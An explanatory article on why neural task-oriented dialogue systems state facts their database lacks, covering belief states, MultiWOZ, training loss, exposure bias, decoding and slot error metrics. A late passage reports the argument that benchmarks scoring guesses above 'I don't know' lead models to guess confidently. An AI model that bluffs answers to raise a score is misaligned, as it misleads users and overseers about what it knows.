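# Ungrounded responses in task-oriented dialogue: why language models state facts their database does not contain, and the auxiliary training objectives meant to prevent it

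## How a task-oriented dialogue system is meant to use its database

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a person complete a task through conversation, such as finding a restaurant, booking a train or checking a calendar. The facts it gives the user (names, prices, addresses, departure times) should come from a database, the table of records the system may draw on, which many papers call a knowledge base. In recent systems the replies are written by a neural language model, which can produce a fluent sentence about a restaurant that is not in the database. A response is ungrounded when it has content that neither the database nor the conversation supports. Most papers call this hallucination.

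How much it matters depends on the kind of conversation. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, note that researchers tolerate more invention in dialogue than in summarisation, especially in open-domain chat, where keeping the user engaged is part of the aim. A booking system has little of that slack. One nonexistent restaurant can make the whole task fail, as Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini (2026), in *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs*, point out. Their example database is small enough to check by eye:

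| Name | Area | Food | Price range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taberna | centre | Spanish | cheap |
| Espana | centre | Spanish | moderate |
| Beirut | centre | Lebanese | cheap |

Each database column is a slot, a named attribute that takes a value. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes informable slots, which a user can search by, from requestable slots, which a user can ask about once the system has offered a place. Area, food and price range are informable, while a phone number is requestable.

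### One turn, step by step

Suppose a user types, "I'm looking for somewhere cheap that does Spanish food." *AuGPT* (Kulhánek, Hudeček and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built on the language model GPT-2 that would handle this request in six steps.

1. The model takes the whole conversation so far as input and writes a belief state, a record of the slot values the user has asked for. Here that is roughly `restaurant { food = Spanish, price range = cheap }`.
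2. Ordinary software parses this string and turns it into a database query.
3. The database returns the records that satisfy the query, in this case Taberna alone.
4. The software reduces the result to a short database state: `restaurant 1 match`.
5. The model receives the conversation, the belief state and the database state as one text, and writes a response with gaps in it: "[name] is a [price range] restaurant serving [food] food."
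6. The software fills the gaps from the retrieved record and the belief state: "Taberna is a cheap restaurant serving Spanish food."

The sentence with gaps is a delexicalised response, and the bracketed words are placeholders. Their main purpose is to reduce the training data a model needs. A model sees each venue name or booking reference only a few times, whereas it can learn to use [name] from every restaurant recommendation in the corpus. Placeholders also mean that the model does not choose the name, but it can still offer a restaurant when the query returned none.

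In this design the model receives only the number of matches from the database, never the word "Taberna". The same holds for SimpleTOD, the system built in *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues, 2020). Its input includes how many rows came back and, in some settings, whether a booking went through. An earlier system, from *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (Wen, Vandyke and colleagues, 2016), compressed the count into six categories, from no match to more than five. The count is enough to choose the kind of reply. With no match the system should say so, with one it can make an offer, and with many it might ask the user to narrow the search.

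Kulhánek and colleagues also put the procedure as a formula. Write $c$ for the conversation so far, $b$ for a belief state and $r$ for the response:

$$p(r \mid c) = \sum_b p(r \mid \mathrm{Query}(b), b, c)\; p(b \mid c)$$

The query is deterministic, so a given belief state always yields the same records. The model has to learn how to infer the belief state from the dialogue, $p(b \mid c)$, and how to word a reply given the result, $p(r \mid \mathrm{Query}(b), b, c)$. The sum runs over every possible belief state, but the working system generates only one, picking the most likely token at each step, and treats it as correct. If the model omits "cheap" from the belief state, the query returns both Spanish restaurants, and the system may recommend Espana in a well-formed sentence.

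### Separate modules and single models

Older systems divided this work among four modules, listed in *End-to-end Task-oriented Dialogue* (Qin, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Language understanding extracts the user's intent and the slot values from the latest message. State tracking updates the belief state. A policy decides what to do next, such as making an offer or asking about price. Language generation puts that decision into words. Engineers trained each module separately, so the modules could not share what they had learned, and a mistake in one affected all those after it.

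Wen and colleagues' 2016 system kept the division into parts but made each part a trained neural network, except for the hand-built component that queries the database. When several records matched, the system picked one at random, kept a pointer to it, and later filled the placeholders with that record's values.

SimpleTOD went further and dropped the separate parts. A single causal language model, which predicts each token of text from the tokens before it, writes the belief state, a list of actions and the delexicalised response. Each training example is one long sequence,

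$$x = [C;\, B;\, D;\, A;\, S]$$

for context, belief state, database result, actions and system response. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the tokens in that sequence, so one loss covers every sub-task. When the system is in use, the database supplies $D$ and the model writes the rest. The belief state in the middle matters for grounding as well as for convenience, since a model that learns only to produce responses may, as Kulhánek and colleagues warn, write words with no relation to the database.

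Other systems have no belief state and no query, and the network takes the records themselves as input. In *Key-Value Retrieval Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Eric, Krishnan and colleagues (2017) split each record into triples such as (dinner, time, 8pm). For each word of the response, their network scores every triple for relevance, and the values in the triples are candidates for the next word alongside the ordinary vocabulary. Qin and colleagues call this approach fully end-to-end. Researchers don't have to label belief states, but the network must also learn to choose the right record, and engineers have no written query to inspect when it offers the wrong restaurant.

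Task-oriented systems built on large language models still use the explicit sequence. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) describes them as predicting a dialogue state, using it to retrieve data, choosing an action and then responding. In *Spec-TOD* (2025), the belief state is written as JSON arguments to a function call, and the database can again return just the number of matching records.

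General-purpose models can also skip the belief state and write the database query directly from the conversation. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight instruction-tuned models that work this way, including Qwen-7B and Llama-70B. In held-out interactions based on the MultiWOZ corpus, five models wrote exactly correct queries 31.8% of the time and completed 27.2% of the tasks. When a user changed a value, say from Spanish to Lebanese, both values stayed readable in the model's internal representations at the points where the user had mentioned them, and both continued to influence the model's action, so forgetting does not seem to be the whole explanation. For models of this kind, much of the trouble starts before the model writes its response. A reply can report the retrieved record faithfully and still be useless because the query was wrong.

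### Grounded and ungrounded responses

Here are four things a system might tell the user who wants cheap Spanish food, each with the result of checking it against the three-restaurant table.

| Response | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| "Taberna serves cheap Spanish food in the centre." | Grounded: every value matches Taberna's record |
| "Casa Pilar serves cheap Spanish food in the centre." | Ungrounded: the restaurant is invented |
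| "Espana serves cheap Spanish food in the centre." | Ungrounded: Espana is real, but its price range is moderate |
| "There are three Spanish restaurants in the centre." | Ungrounded: only two records match |

The wrong count comes from a model-generated dialogue that Labruna and colleagues print. A little later, the user asks for a cheap Spanish restaurant and the system offers Beirut, correctly describing it as cheap and Lebanese. Every value in that offer matches the database, so checking the sentence against the database alone would miss the error, which is that the user asked for Spanish food. Labruna and colleagues therefore distinguish domain inconsistencies, which contradict the database, from dialogic inconsistencies, which contradict what the speakers have already established.

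*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines support more exactly. A statement $s$ is attributable to a source $P$ if an ordinary hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to $P$, $s$". The source can be a passage of text or part of a structured store of facts. Rashkin and colleagues tried the test on descriptions of tables, among other things.

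Under this definition, a statement has to make sense on its own, so a reply like "It's cheap" must first become "Taberna is cheap". Support may also involve some reasoning, including arithmetic, so "Two restaurants in the centre serve Spanish food" is grounded even though no cell of the table contains the number two.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of this test. Casa Pilar might really have opened near Taberna last week. The recommendation would then be true but still ungrounded, because the system had no basis for it. If Taberna has raised its prices and nobody has updated the record, "Taberna is cheap" is grounded but false. Someone would have to correct the database, because changing the language model would not help.

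Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, use the term factual hallucination for content that is correct but absent from the source. For example, one of their summarisation models correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article it was summarising did not give the year. They were willing to accept such additions when these improved a summary, but the same additions are harder to defend in a booking system, which cannot reserve a table at a restaurant missing from its records, even if the restaurant exists. Moreover, over 90% of the content that the summarisation systems of 2020 added from outside the article was wrong.

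### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Maynez and colleagues also sorted hallucinations by where the material came from, and Ji and colleagues turned this into two general definitions. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while the source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic one. In their example for task-oriented dialogue, the instruction is to tell the user about the Pickwick Hotel, which has a moderate price range. A response that gives the hotel a high price range is an intrinsic hallucination, and one that places it in San Diego is extrinsic because the instruction gives no location.

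In the restaurant example, calling Espana cheap is an intrinsic error. Telling the user that Taberna has a terrace would be extrinsic, because the table has no column for terraces. Casa Pilar is harder to classify. Ji and colleagues class a hotel that appears from nowhere as extrinsic, because it cannot be verified against the system's knowledge base. But the classification depends on what a missing record means. Under the closed-world assumption, a table is complete and anything absent from it is false, so Casa Pilar contradicts the database. The wrong count raises the same issue, since a third Spanish restaurant might exist that nobody has entered. For a system that can only book what its table contains, the closed-world reading seems natural, at least for claims about which places are on offer.

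*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, because people now often question a model without giving it a source document. It defines intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the input or lacks support in it. An invented restaurant could therefore be extrinsic in a paper from 2022 and intrinsic in one from 2025. The older definitions fit a system with a database better, because the model's training data is not a reliable source for which restaurants the system can offer.

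### The three corpora

Most research on this problem uses three collections of dialogues, all made with the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which one person plays the user and another plays the system.

CamRest676, from Wen and colleagues' 2016 work, contains 676 dialogues about finding a restaurant in Cambridge, England. Its database has 99 restaurants, which users can search by food, price range and area.

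In 2017, Eric and colleagues released the Stanford in-car dataset, which contains 3,031 dialogues about calendar scheduling, weather and navigation. Each dialogue has its own small table, usually six or seven rows, which only the person playing the car assistant could see. Tables this small suit models that take the records directly as input.

MultiWOZ is the largest of the three and the main test bed. It has 10,438 dialogues between a tourist and an information clerk, across seven domains: restaurants, hotels, attractions, trains, taxis, hospitals and police. The person playing the clerk entered the user's wishes in a web form that queried the database, and those entries became the belief-state labels. Budzianowski and colleagues deliberately gave some users goals that no record could satisfy, so in some turns the right answer is that nothing matches. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 corrected many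 of the labels.

Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) point out in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* that the MultiWOZ database contains no information about whether a booking is possible, because the people playing the clerk were sometimes instructed to refuse one. When a clerk in the corpus tells a tourist that the table is booked, no record in the database supports this, and a model trained on these dialogues learns to write the same kind of unsupported statement.

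## Why training on responses alone produces invented content

The usual training loss does not distinguish replies that the database supports from replies that it doesn't, such as the booking refusals that MultiWOZ clerks gave on instruction.

### The loss and the ten replies

Take a dialogue context $c$ and the reply $r$ that a human clerk wrote, made up of the tokens $r_1, \dots, r_T$. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

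$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(c,r)} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid r_{<t}, c)$$

where $r_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, write out the same loss for translation, with a source sentence in place of the dialogue. Each term is small when the model gives a high probability to the token the clerk used next. No term compares the reply with the database. If the clerk named a restaurant that doesn't exist, the loss falls as the model becomes likelier to name it too.

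Developers can add the database result $d$ to the input, so that the model predicts $p_\theta(r_t \mid r_{<t}, c, d)$. The model can then use the records, but the target is still the clerk's wording. An accurate reply that differs from that wording gets a higher loss than an inaccurate one that matches it.

Suppose ten training dialogues contain the request for cheap Spanish food in the centre. Six clerks recommended El Olivo, which has since closed and left the database. Three recommended Taberna, and one said that nothing matched. A model that never sees the database has no way to tell these ten situations apart. If it gives the three replies the probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, its loss is

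$$-(6\log q_1 + 3\log q_2 + \log q_3)$$

which is lowest at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the frequencies in the training data. The current table supports only the Taberna reply. (The claim that nothing matches is wrong as well, since Taberna does.) A reply sampled from this model is therefore unsupported 70% of the time.

The model's average loss is about 0.90 per reply, using natural logarithms. A model that gave Taberna a probability of 0.98 and each of the other replies 0.01 would be far more useful to the person looking for dinner, but its average loss on the same ten dialogues would be 3.23. Further training would therefore shift probability back towards El Olivo.

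Always choosing the most probable reply makes this worse, because the system then recommends El Olivo every time. Replacing names with placeholders (delexicalisation) helps more. Nine of the ten replies become an offer of [name], which the software fills with Taberna, and only the tenth is wrong. But if Taberna closes too, the model will still make an offer 90% of the time.

Saley, Das and colleagues (2023) point out in *DKAF* that developers often have only the latest copy of a database, while their training dialogues are older and may mention restaurants that have since closed. They simulated this with two existing corpora, using Yelp check-ins to decide when restaurants were available. In the version based on the synthetic bAbI dialogues, 35.8% of dialogues conflicted with the final database. SimpleTOD, adapted to work without belief-state labels, got every reply right in 90.6% of the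 test dialogues. Saley and colleagues then estimated the state of the database at the time of each training dialogue by adding and deleting rows to fit the conversation. Training on these reconstructed tables raised the figure to 99.2%.

A cruder set of rules removed every conflict but deleted 1,014 rows instead of 207, and accuracy fell to 53.1%. Saley and colleagues attribute the drop to the deletions, which disrupted the patterns in how the agent chooses a restaurant. So the table must agree with the reply and also allow the model to learn why the agent chose that reply over another.

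### Why a model may ignore records it can see

In the response "Taberna is a cheap restaurant serving Spanish food", only the name has to come from the database. The user's request already supplies "cheap" and "Spanish", and a model can predict most of the other words from ordinary English. Many other responses, such as "What day would you like the booking for?", require no database record. Because the loss weights every token equally, a model can reduce it a great deal by learning the usual wording of responses, without learning to use the database.

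Once the model has learned the phrasing, names and numbers account for much of the remaining loss, so training should push it to predict them better. It can do this by copying the name from the record or by memorising which names tend to follow which requests. When the database stays the same throughout the corpus, as in MultiWOZ, both methods can give the right answer, and the loss does not favour copying. But a model that has memorised names can recommend a restaurant that has since closed or miss one that has opened. Copying is also harder when records look alike to the model.

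Models trained on MultiWOZ have plenty of opportunity to memorise names. Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, found that Cambridge accounts for half of all train destinations. The original test set has the same bias, so a model that has memorised names can still score well on it. When Qian and colleagues replaced the names in the test set with unseen ones, joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which the whole belief state is correct, dropped by 29%. They measured belief states, not responses, but an error in the belief state sends the wrong query to the database.

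Saley and colleagues think SimpleTOD took a stranger shortcut, reading restaurants' ratings off their names. Restaurants in the bAbI dialogues have names like "resto_rome_cheap_thai_2stars", and the agent recommends them in order of rating. When the researchers replaced the rating in each name with a random letter, the model's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 49.7%.

Giving the model a database result does not reliably stop it from inventing facts either. Kulhánek and colleagues had expert annotators hold 130 conversations with AuGPT, which receives the number of matching records before it writes a response. Fifty conversations contained at least one error, and the most common kind was a hallucinated value, with 21 cases. In one example from the paper, the system confirms a restaurant booking with an invented reference number.

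### Faulty training data

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, examined how often human replies go beyond their source. Their main corpus was Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one person chats about a topic with another who can see a short passage from Wikipedia. Two linguists judged 200 of the human replies and found 19.7% wholly hallucinated and 42.3% partly so, a total of 62.0%. The same linguists then judged 200 replies from GPT-2 after fine-tuning on this corpus, and found 81.2% wholly or partly hallucinated. In two similar corpora, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, the totals were 66.5% and 63.9% for humans, and 81.5% and 79.0% for GPT-2.

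The 62.0% figure comes from document-grounded chat, so it is a poor guide to how much of MultiWOZ, which contains booking dialogue, is unsupported. The linguists applied a strict standard, counting personal opinions, feelings and experiences as hallucinations unless the passage supported them. Such remarks made up about half of the hallucinations in the human Wizard of Wikipedia replies, and a clerk looking up a train has less reason to make them.

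If GPT-2 had merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data, about 62% of its replies would have contained hallucinations, but the actual rate was 19 points higher. Dziri and colleagues proposed several explanations for the difference, including exposure bias, the way replies are sampled, and patterns learned in pre-training, but left investigating them to later work. However, they also found that one model, trained with control tokens, hallucinated less often than the people in Wizard of Wikipedia.

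The sampling method is one possible contributor. The audit generated replies by nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.6, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches 60% and discards the rest. Applied to the choice among the ten replies in the example, that setting would keep only El Olivo and raise the unsupported share from 70% to 100%. If hallucination is the majority pattern in the data, discarding less common alternatives could amplify it, but whether this happened in the audit is unknown.

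*FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) later tested the effect of the data directly. Paid workers rewrote the unsupported replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, which meant editing 84.7% of the knowledgeable speaker's replies. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful to the source. The researchers then trained the language model T5 on each version. Human judges found hallucinations in 55.8% of T5's replies after training on the original data and in 23.2% after training on the corrected data, even though the corrected set was about a third as large.

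That is good evidence that faulty training data causes much of the invented content in this kind of chat. But cleaning the data has limits. Only 5.6% of the corrected replies checked were unfaithful, yet the model trained on them hallucinated at about four times that rate.

Evidence from the restaurant domain is less clear. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, studied systems that turn a list of slots and values into a sentence, which is the last step of a task-oriented system. Their corpus, E2E, came from crowd workers who often left out some of the facts or added others. Dušek and colleagues kept the workers' sentences and used a script to correct the lists, so that each list contained what its sentence actually expressed. They measured the slot error rate:

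$$\text{SER} = \frac{\text{added} + \text{missing} + \text{wrong}}{\text{all slots in the input}}$$

The results below are for TGen, a neural generator, on the original test set. The reranker chooses the candidate sentence that seems to fit the input best.

| System and training data | Added | Missing | Wrong | Slot error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranker, original | 0.06% | 15.77% | 0.11% | 15.94% |
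| No reranker, cleaned | 0.20% | 0.56% | 0.21% | 0.97% |
| Reranker, original | 0.14% | 4.11% | 0.03% | 4.27% |
| Reranker, cleaned | 0.10% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.12% |

The overall improvement is large, and almost all of it comes from fewer omissions. Added content was rare to begin with, and without the reranker it increased slightly after cleaning. The experiment therefore shows that a generator learns to leave things out from training texts that do so, but it provides little evidence about whether cleaner data stop a system from making things up. The script also checks only for the corpus's own slots, so it would not count an invented terrace as an addition. The slot error rate of a second generator, SC-LSTM, fell only from 31.51% to 29.37%.

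Kulhánek and colleagues filtered out whole dialogues, keeping only the MultiWOZ conversations in which the user's stated goal agreed with the labels on the individual turns. This removed about 30% of the training data. Over 1,000 conversations with a simulated user for each version, the system's success rate was 60.1% with the filter and 57.7% without it. Chance alone could plausibly produce this 2.4-point difference.

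On the MultiWOZ test set, the best success rate, 69.1%, came from a variant trained without the filter and without a further loss that discourages repeated words. Adding the filter to this variant lowered its test-set success rate to 66.9% but raised its simulated success rate from 58.4% to 59.3%. Even a clear gain would have been indirect evidence about grounding, because the filter compares goals with labels and does not check a clerk's reply against the database.

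### Exposure bias

During training, the model predicts each token from the human's earlier tokens (teacher forcing), but in use it predicts each token from its own earlier output. This mismatch is called exposure bias. The training data contain no replies in which the model has already made a mistake, and researchers suspect that the mismatch makes models rely too heavily on what they have just written. For example, if the model writes "El" where the record supports only "Taberna", the most natural continuation may be "Olivo", followed by an address to match.

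The main evidence comes from machine translation. Wang and Sennrich trained German-to-English systems on medical texts and tested them on other material, including subtitles and the Koran. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. One system produced "Do not drive or use machines" from a Koranic instruction not to listen to those who deny the truth.

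They compared ordinary maximum likelihood with minimum risk training, which generates several whole translations from the model, scores each against the human version, and reduces the expected error:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{\tilde y} P(\tilde y \mid x; \theta)\, \Delta(\tilde y, y)$$

Here $\tilde y$ is a translation from the model, $y$ is the human one, and $\Delta$ measures how far apart they are. The model learns from its own output, so exposure bias does not arise. On unfamiliar material, hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% for one version of the system and from 33% to 26% for another. On medical texts, the rate was only 1–2% to start with.

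Wang and Sennrich also looked at the probability the system gave to each successive word. On unfamiliar material, it gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability than a random medical sentence only for the first few words. After that the probabilities were similar, so a wrong translation was penalized almost entirely for how it began.

These findings are consistent with the explanation but do not fully isolate it. Minimum risk training also differs from maximum likelihood in scoring whole sentences instead of single words. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) notes that Wang and Sennrich did not directly measure whether the model over-relied on its earlier words. In task-oriented dialogue, exposure bias remains a conjectured cause of invented content. The translation results suggest that it would matter least when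 test dialogues resemble the training data, as they do in MultiWOZ, and more when a system moves to a new town or a new kind of business.

### Sampling

A trained model assigns probabilities to words, and a separate procedure uses them to choose the words of a reply. In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of procedure matters. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on conversations paired with facts from a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object and so is closer to a database than a Wikipedia passage is. Human annotators then judged 300 replies for each procedure.

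| Procedure | How it chooses | Replies with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | Most probable token each time | 21.3% |
| Beam search | Keeps several high-probability candidates | 25.7% |
| Nucleus sampling, 0.9 | Samples from the top 90% of probability | 31.7% |
| Nucleus sampling, 0.5 | Samples from the top 50% of probability | 33.0% |
| Top-k sampling | Samples from the 20 most probable tokens | 40.3% |

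The same model invented content almost twice as often under top-k sampling as under greedy search. The narrower form of nucleus sampling should behave more like greedy search but did slightly worse than the wider form, though with 300 replies each, that difference could easily be chance. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) found a similar pattern in chat based on retrieved documents. Beam search gave the best scores, while procedures with more variety produced replies that overlapped less with the source text. The researchers inferred hallucination from this overlap when comparing the procedures.

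Cautious decoding does worse in the ten-reply example because the most probable reply is wrong. Sampling produces Taberna three times in ten, whereas greedy search never does. So cautious decoding helps when the model's first choice is usually right, which seems to have been the case for GPT-2 with the relevant facts in its input. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that low-temperature sampling, which favours the most probable tokens more strongly, can reinforce false associations from training. Similarly, in the translation experiments, hallucinations on unfamiliar material rose from 28% to 37% when Wang and Sennrich widened the beam from 1 candidate to 50.

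Random sampling explains only part of the problem in recent instruction-tuned models. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) resampled answers in which Mistral and Qwen models had confidently named the wrong entity. At a common temperature setting of 0.7, the same wrong name recurred in 68.4% of samples for Mistral and 72.3% for Qwen, and the right name appeared in fewer than 7.1%. Raising the temperature to 1.0 made the wrong name less frequent, but the text became incoherent and no more accurate. These figures don't describe hallucinations in general, because the errors were selected for the model's confidence and so were the most likely to recur. They do show that some errors come from the probabilities the model has learned, so no sampling setting will remove them.

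Sampling can also make a dialogue system less repetitive, which is why Kulhánek and colleagues used nucleus sampling for the reply. They used greedy search for the belief state, where variety has no value. In *Neural Path Hunter*, decoding methods that produced fewer generic replies tended to produce more hallucinated ones.

### Habits from pre-training, and the Kalai bound

Language models are pre-trained on a vast amount of internet text before fine-tuning on booking dialogues. Dziri and colleagues suggested in their audit that pre-training shapes how the models behave, but they did not test this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect errors from pre-training even when the text contains none.

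The argument rests on a comparison between generating statements and recognising valid ones. A model that generates only valid statements must, in effect, distinguish them from invalid ones. If it is bad at the second task, it will make mistakes at the first:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

- $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid plausible statements, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of erroneous ones. The vertical bars give the number of statements in each.
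- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the pre-trained model $\hat p$ generates a statement from $\mathcal{E}$.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the model's error rate on an "Is-It-Valid" test. Half the test items come from the training distribution $p$, which contains only valid statements, and half are random errors. A statement $x$ counts as accepted if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If $A$ is the set of accepted statements, $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$, the difference between the total probability that the model and the training distribution give to that set.

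The bound follows in a few steps. Write $\bar A$ for the rejected statements. The test has two kinds of mistake, rejecting valid statements and accepting errors, so

$$2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = p(\bar A) + \frac{|A \cap \mathcal{E}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}$$

The first term is at most $\hat p(\bar A) + \delta$ by the definition of $\delta$. Each rejected valid statement has a model probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they contribute at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ to $\hat p(\bar A)$. The rest of $\hat p(\bar A)$ is the probability of generating a rejected error. Each accepted error has a model probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the second term is at most the model's total probability of generating accepted errors. Adding the two bounds gives $2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \leq \text{err} + |\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}| + \delta$, which rearranges to the bound.

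Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their example. No pattern links a person to a date, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has not seen, and its error rate on the validity test, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, is high. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so if "I don't know" also counts as valid, the ratio term is 2/364, or about 0.005. With an $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of 0.2 and a $\delta$ of 0.02, the model must then generate errors at least 37% of the time. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid errors but fit its training text badly. Ordinary pre-training keeps $\delta$ small because, whenever $\delta$ is not zero, rescaling the probabilities of the accepted statements would reduce the loss.

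A second version of the bound includes prompts. Its ratio term is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt. This version can be applied to a booking system by treating the conversation and the retrieved records together as the prompt. Nobody can deduce a stranger's birthday, but checking "Taberna is cheap" against a row that lists it as cheap takes only a comparison. If a model makes that comparison reliably, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ can fall to zero. The right-hand side is then zero or negative, so the inequality still holds but doesn't imply that a model must invent restaurants when the right record is in its input.

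The argument applies with more force to a model that cannot use the records, or does not. Kalai and colleagues consider an old-fashioned language model that sees only the previous two words and must complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". It can't tell whether to continue with "her mind" or "his mind", and if both prompts are equally common it must be wrong at least half the time. A response model that disregards the database is in the same position. Imagine two equally common situations with identical conversations. In one, Taberna is the only match. In the other, Taberna has closed and Espana has cut its prices. If the model names Taberna with probability $q$ and Espana otherwise, its error rate is

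$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}q = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever the value of $q$.

A model can also give a wrong answer when the input contains the right one. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's errors to the model being poorly suited to the task, partly because it processes text in chunks instead of single letters. A system that miscounts the Spanish restaurants in a table may be failing in a similar way.

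Other features of booking dialogue fit the theory less well. The bound assumes that the training data contain no errors, but seven of the ten replies in the earlier example are wrong by the current table. Kalai and colleagues expect noisy data to raise error rates further but do not say by how much. Small tables also weaken the bound. If the only possible mistakes were to name one of the other two restaurants, the ratio term would be 1/2, and the model could get a quarter of the validity test wrong before the bound implied any wrong replies. The claim that $\delta$ stays small applies to models fresh from pre-training, and later training can change their calibration.

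Kalai and colleagues separately explain why models still invent content after that later training. Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model optimised for them scores better by guessing. They argue that adding search does not remove this incentive, because guessing still improves the score whenever the search does not settle the question. The equivalent for a booking system would be a score that gives no credit for correctly telling the user that nothing matches.

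## Scores that compare a response with a reference or a goal

Researchers usually score a task-oriented system by comparing its output with a fixed target. Slot error rate compares a sentence with the list of facts it should express. Entity F1 and BLEU compare a response with the one a human clerk wrote, and the inform and success rates compare a dialogue with the user's goal. An invented fact lowers one of these scores only if it makes the output match the target less closely.

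### Slot error rate

Slot error rate, the measure in the E2E cleaning experiment, has more than one formula. Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, computed it as

$$\text{ERR} = \frac{p + q}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of slots in the list, $p$ is the number missing from the sentence and $q$ is the number of redundant ones. Their generator wrote placeholders instead of values, so a program could count the slots by exact matching.

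Many later generators write at least some values as ordinary words, which are harder to count. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019), in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, used a script that recognises values in finished text, and they counted more kinds of error. They were reporting on the E2E Challenge, a competition to describe restaurants that drew 62 systems from 17 institutions. Their formula adds repetitions to the three errors that the earlier study of noisy E2E data counted:

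$$\text{SER} = \frac{\text{missed} + \text{added} + \text{wrong value} + \text{repeated}}{\text{all slots in the input}}$$

Suppose the list is name = Taberna, area = centre, food = Spanish, price range = cheap, and the generator writes "[name] is a family-friendly [food] restaurant serving [food] dishes at [price range] prices, with a terrace." The software then fills in the price range from the wrong row of the database. The user reads, "Taberna is a family-friendly Spanish restaurant serving Spanish dishes at moderate prices, with a terrace."

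| Error | 2015 count | E2E Challenge count |
|---|---|---|
| Area missing | 1 | 1 |
| Food given twice | 1 | 1 |
| "Moderate" instead of "cheap" | 0 | 1 |
| "Family-friendly" added | 0 | 1 |
| "With a terrace" added | 0 | 0 |
| Slot error rate | 2/4 = 50% | 4/4 = 100% |

The 2015 count checks for the expected price placeholder, so the value that later fills it doesn't affect the result. It also misses "family-friendly", because a yes-or-no slot has no value to replace with a placeholder. Wen and colleagues acknowledged this limit, which also affects slots where the user doesn't care about the value. The E2E data have a slot for family-friendliness, so a script can search for the phrase, but it still doesn't count the terrace.

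Wen and colleagues used their count to test the semantically conditioned LSTM, or SC-LSTM, a recurrent network with something like a checklist inside it. A vector $\mathbf{d}_0$ marks the slots to express. At each word, a gate $\mathbf{r}_t$ with values between 0 and 1 shrinks the entries for slots the network has dealt with:

$$\mathbf{d}_t = \mathbf{r}_t \odot \mathbf{d}_{t-1}$$

The training loss penalizes whatever is left in the vector at the end of the sentence, an early auxiliary objective aimed at omissions. The researchers collected about 5,000 responses on San Francisco restaurants and as many on hotels. For each list of slots, the network generated 20 candidate sentences, and a ranking step kept the best five.

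| Generator | Slot errors, restaurants | BLEU, restaurants | Slot errors, hotels | BLEU, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted rules | 0.0% | 0.451 | 0.0% | 0.560 |
| LSTM without gates | 1.79% | 0.714 | 1.93% | 0.817 |
| SC-LSTM | 0.62% | 0.711 | 0.78% | 0.802 |
| SC-LSTM with two layers | 0.46% | 0.731 | 0.41% | 0.832 |

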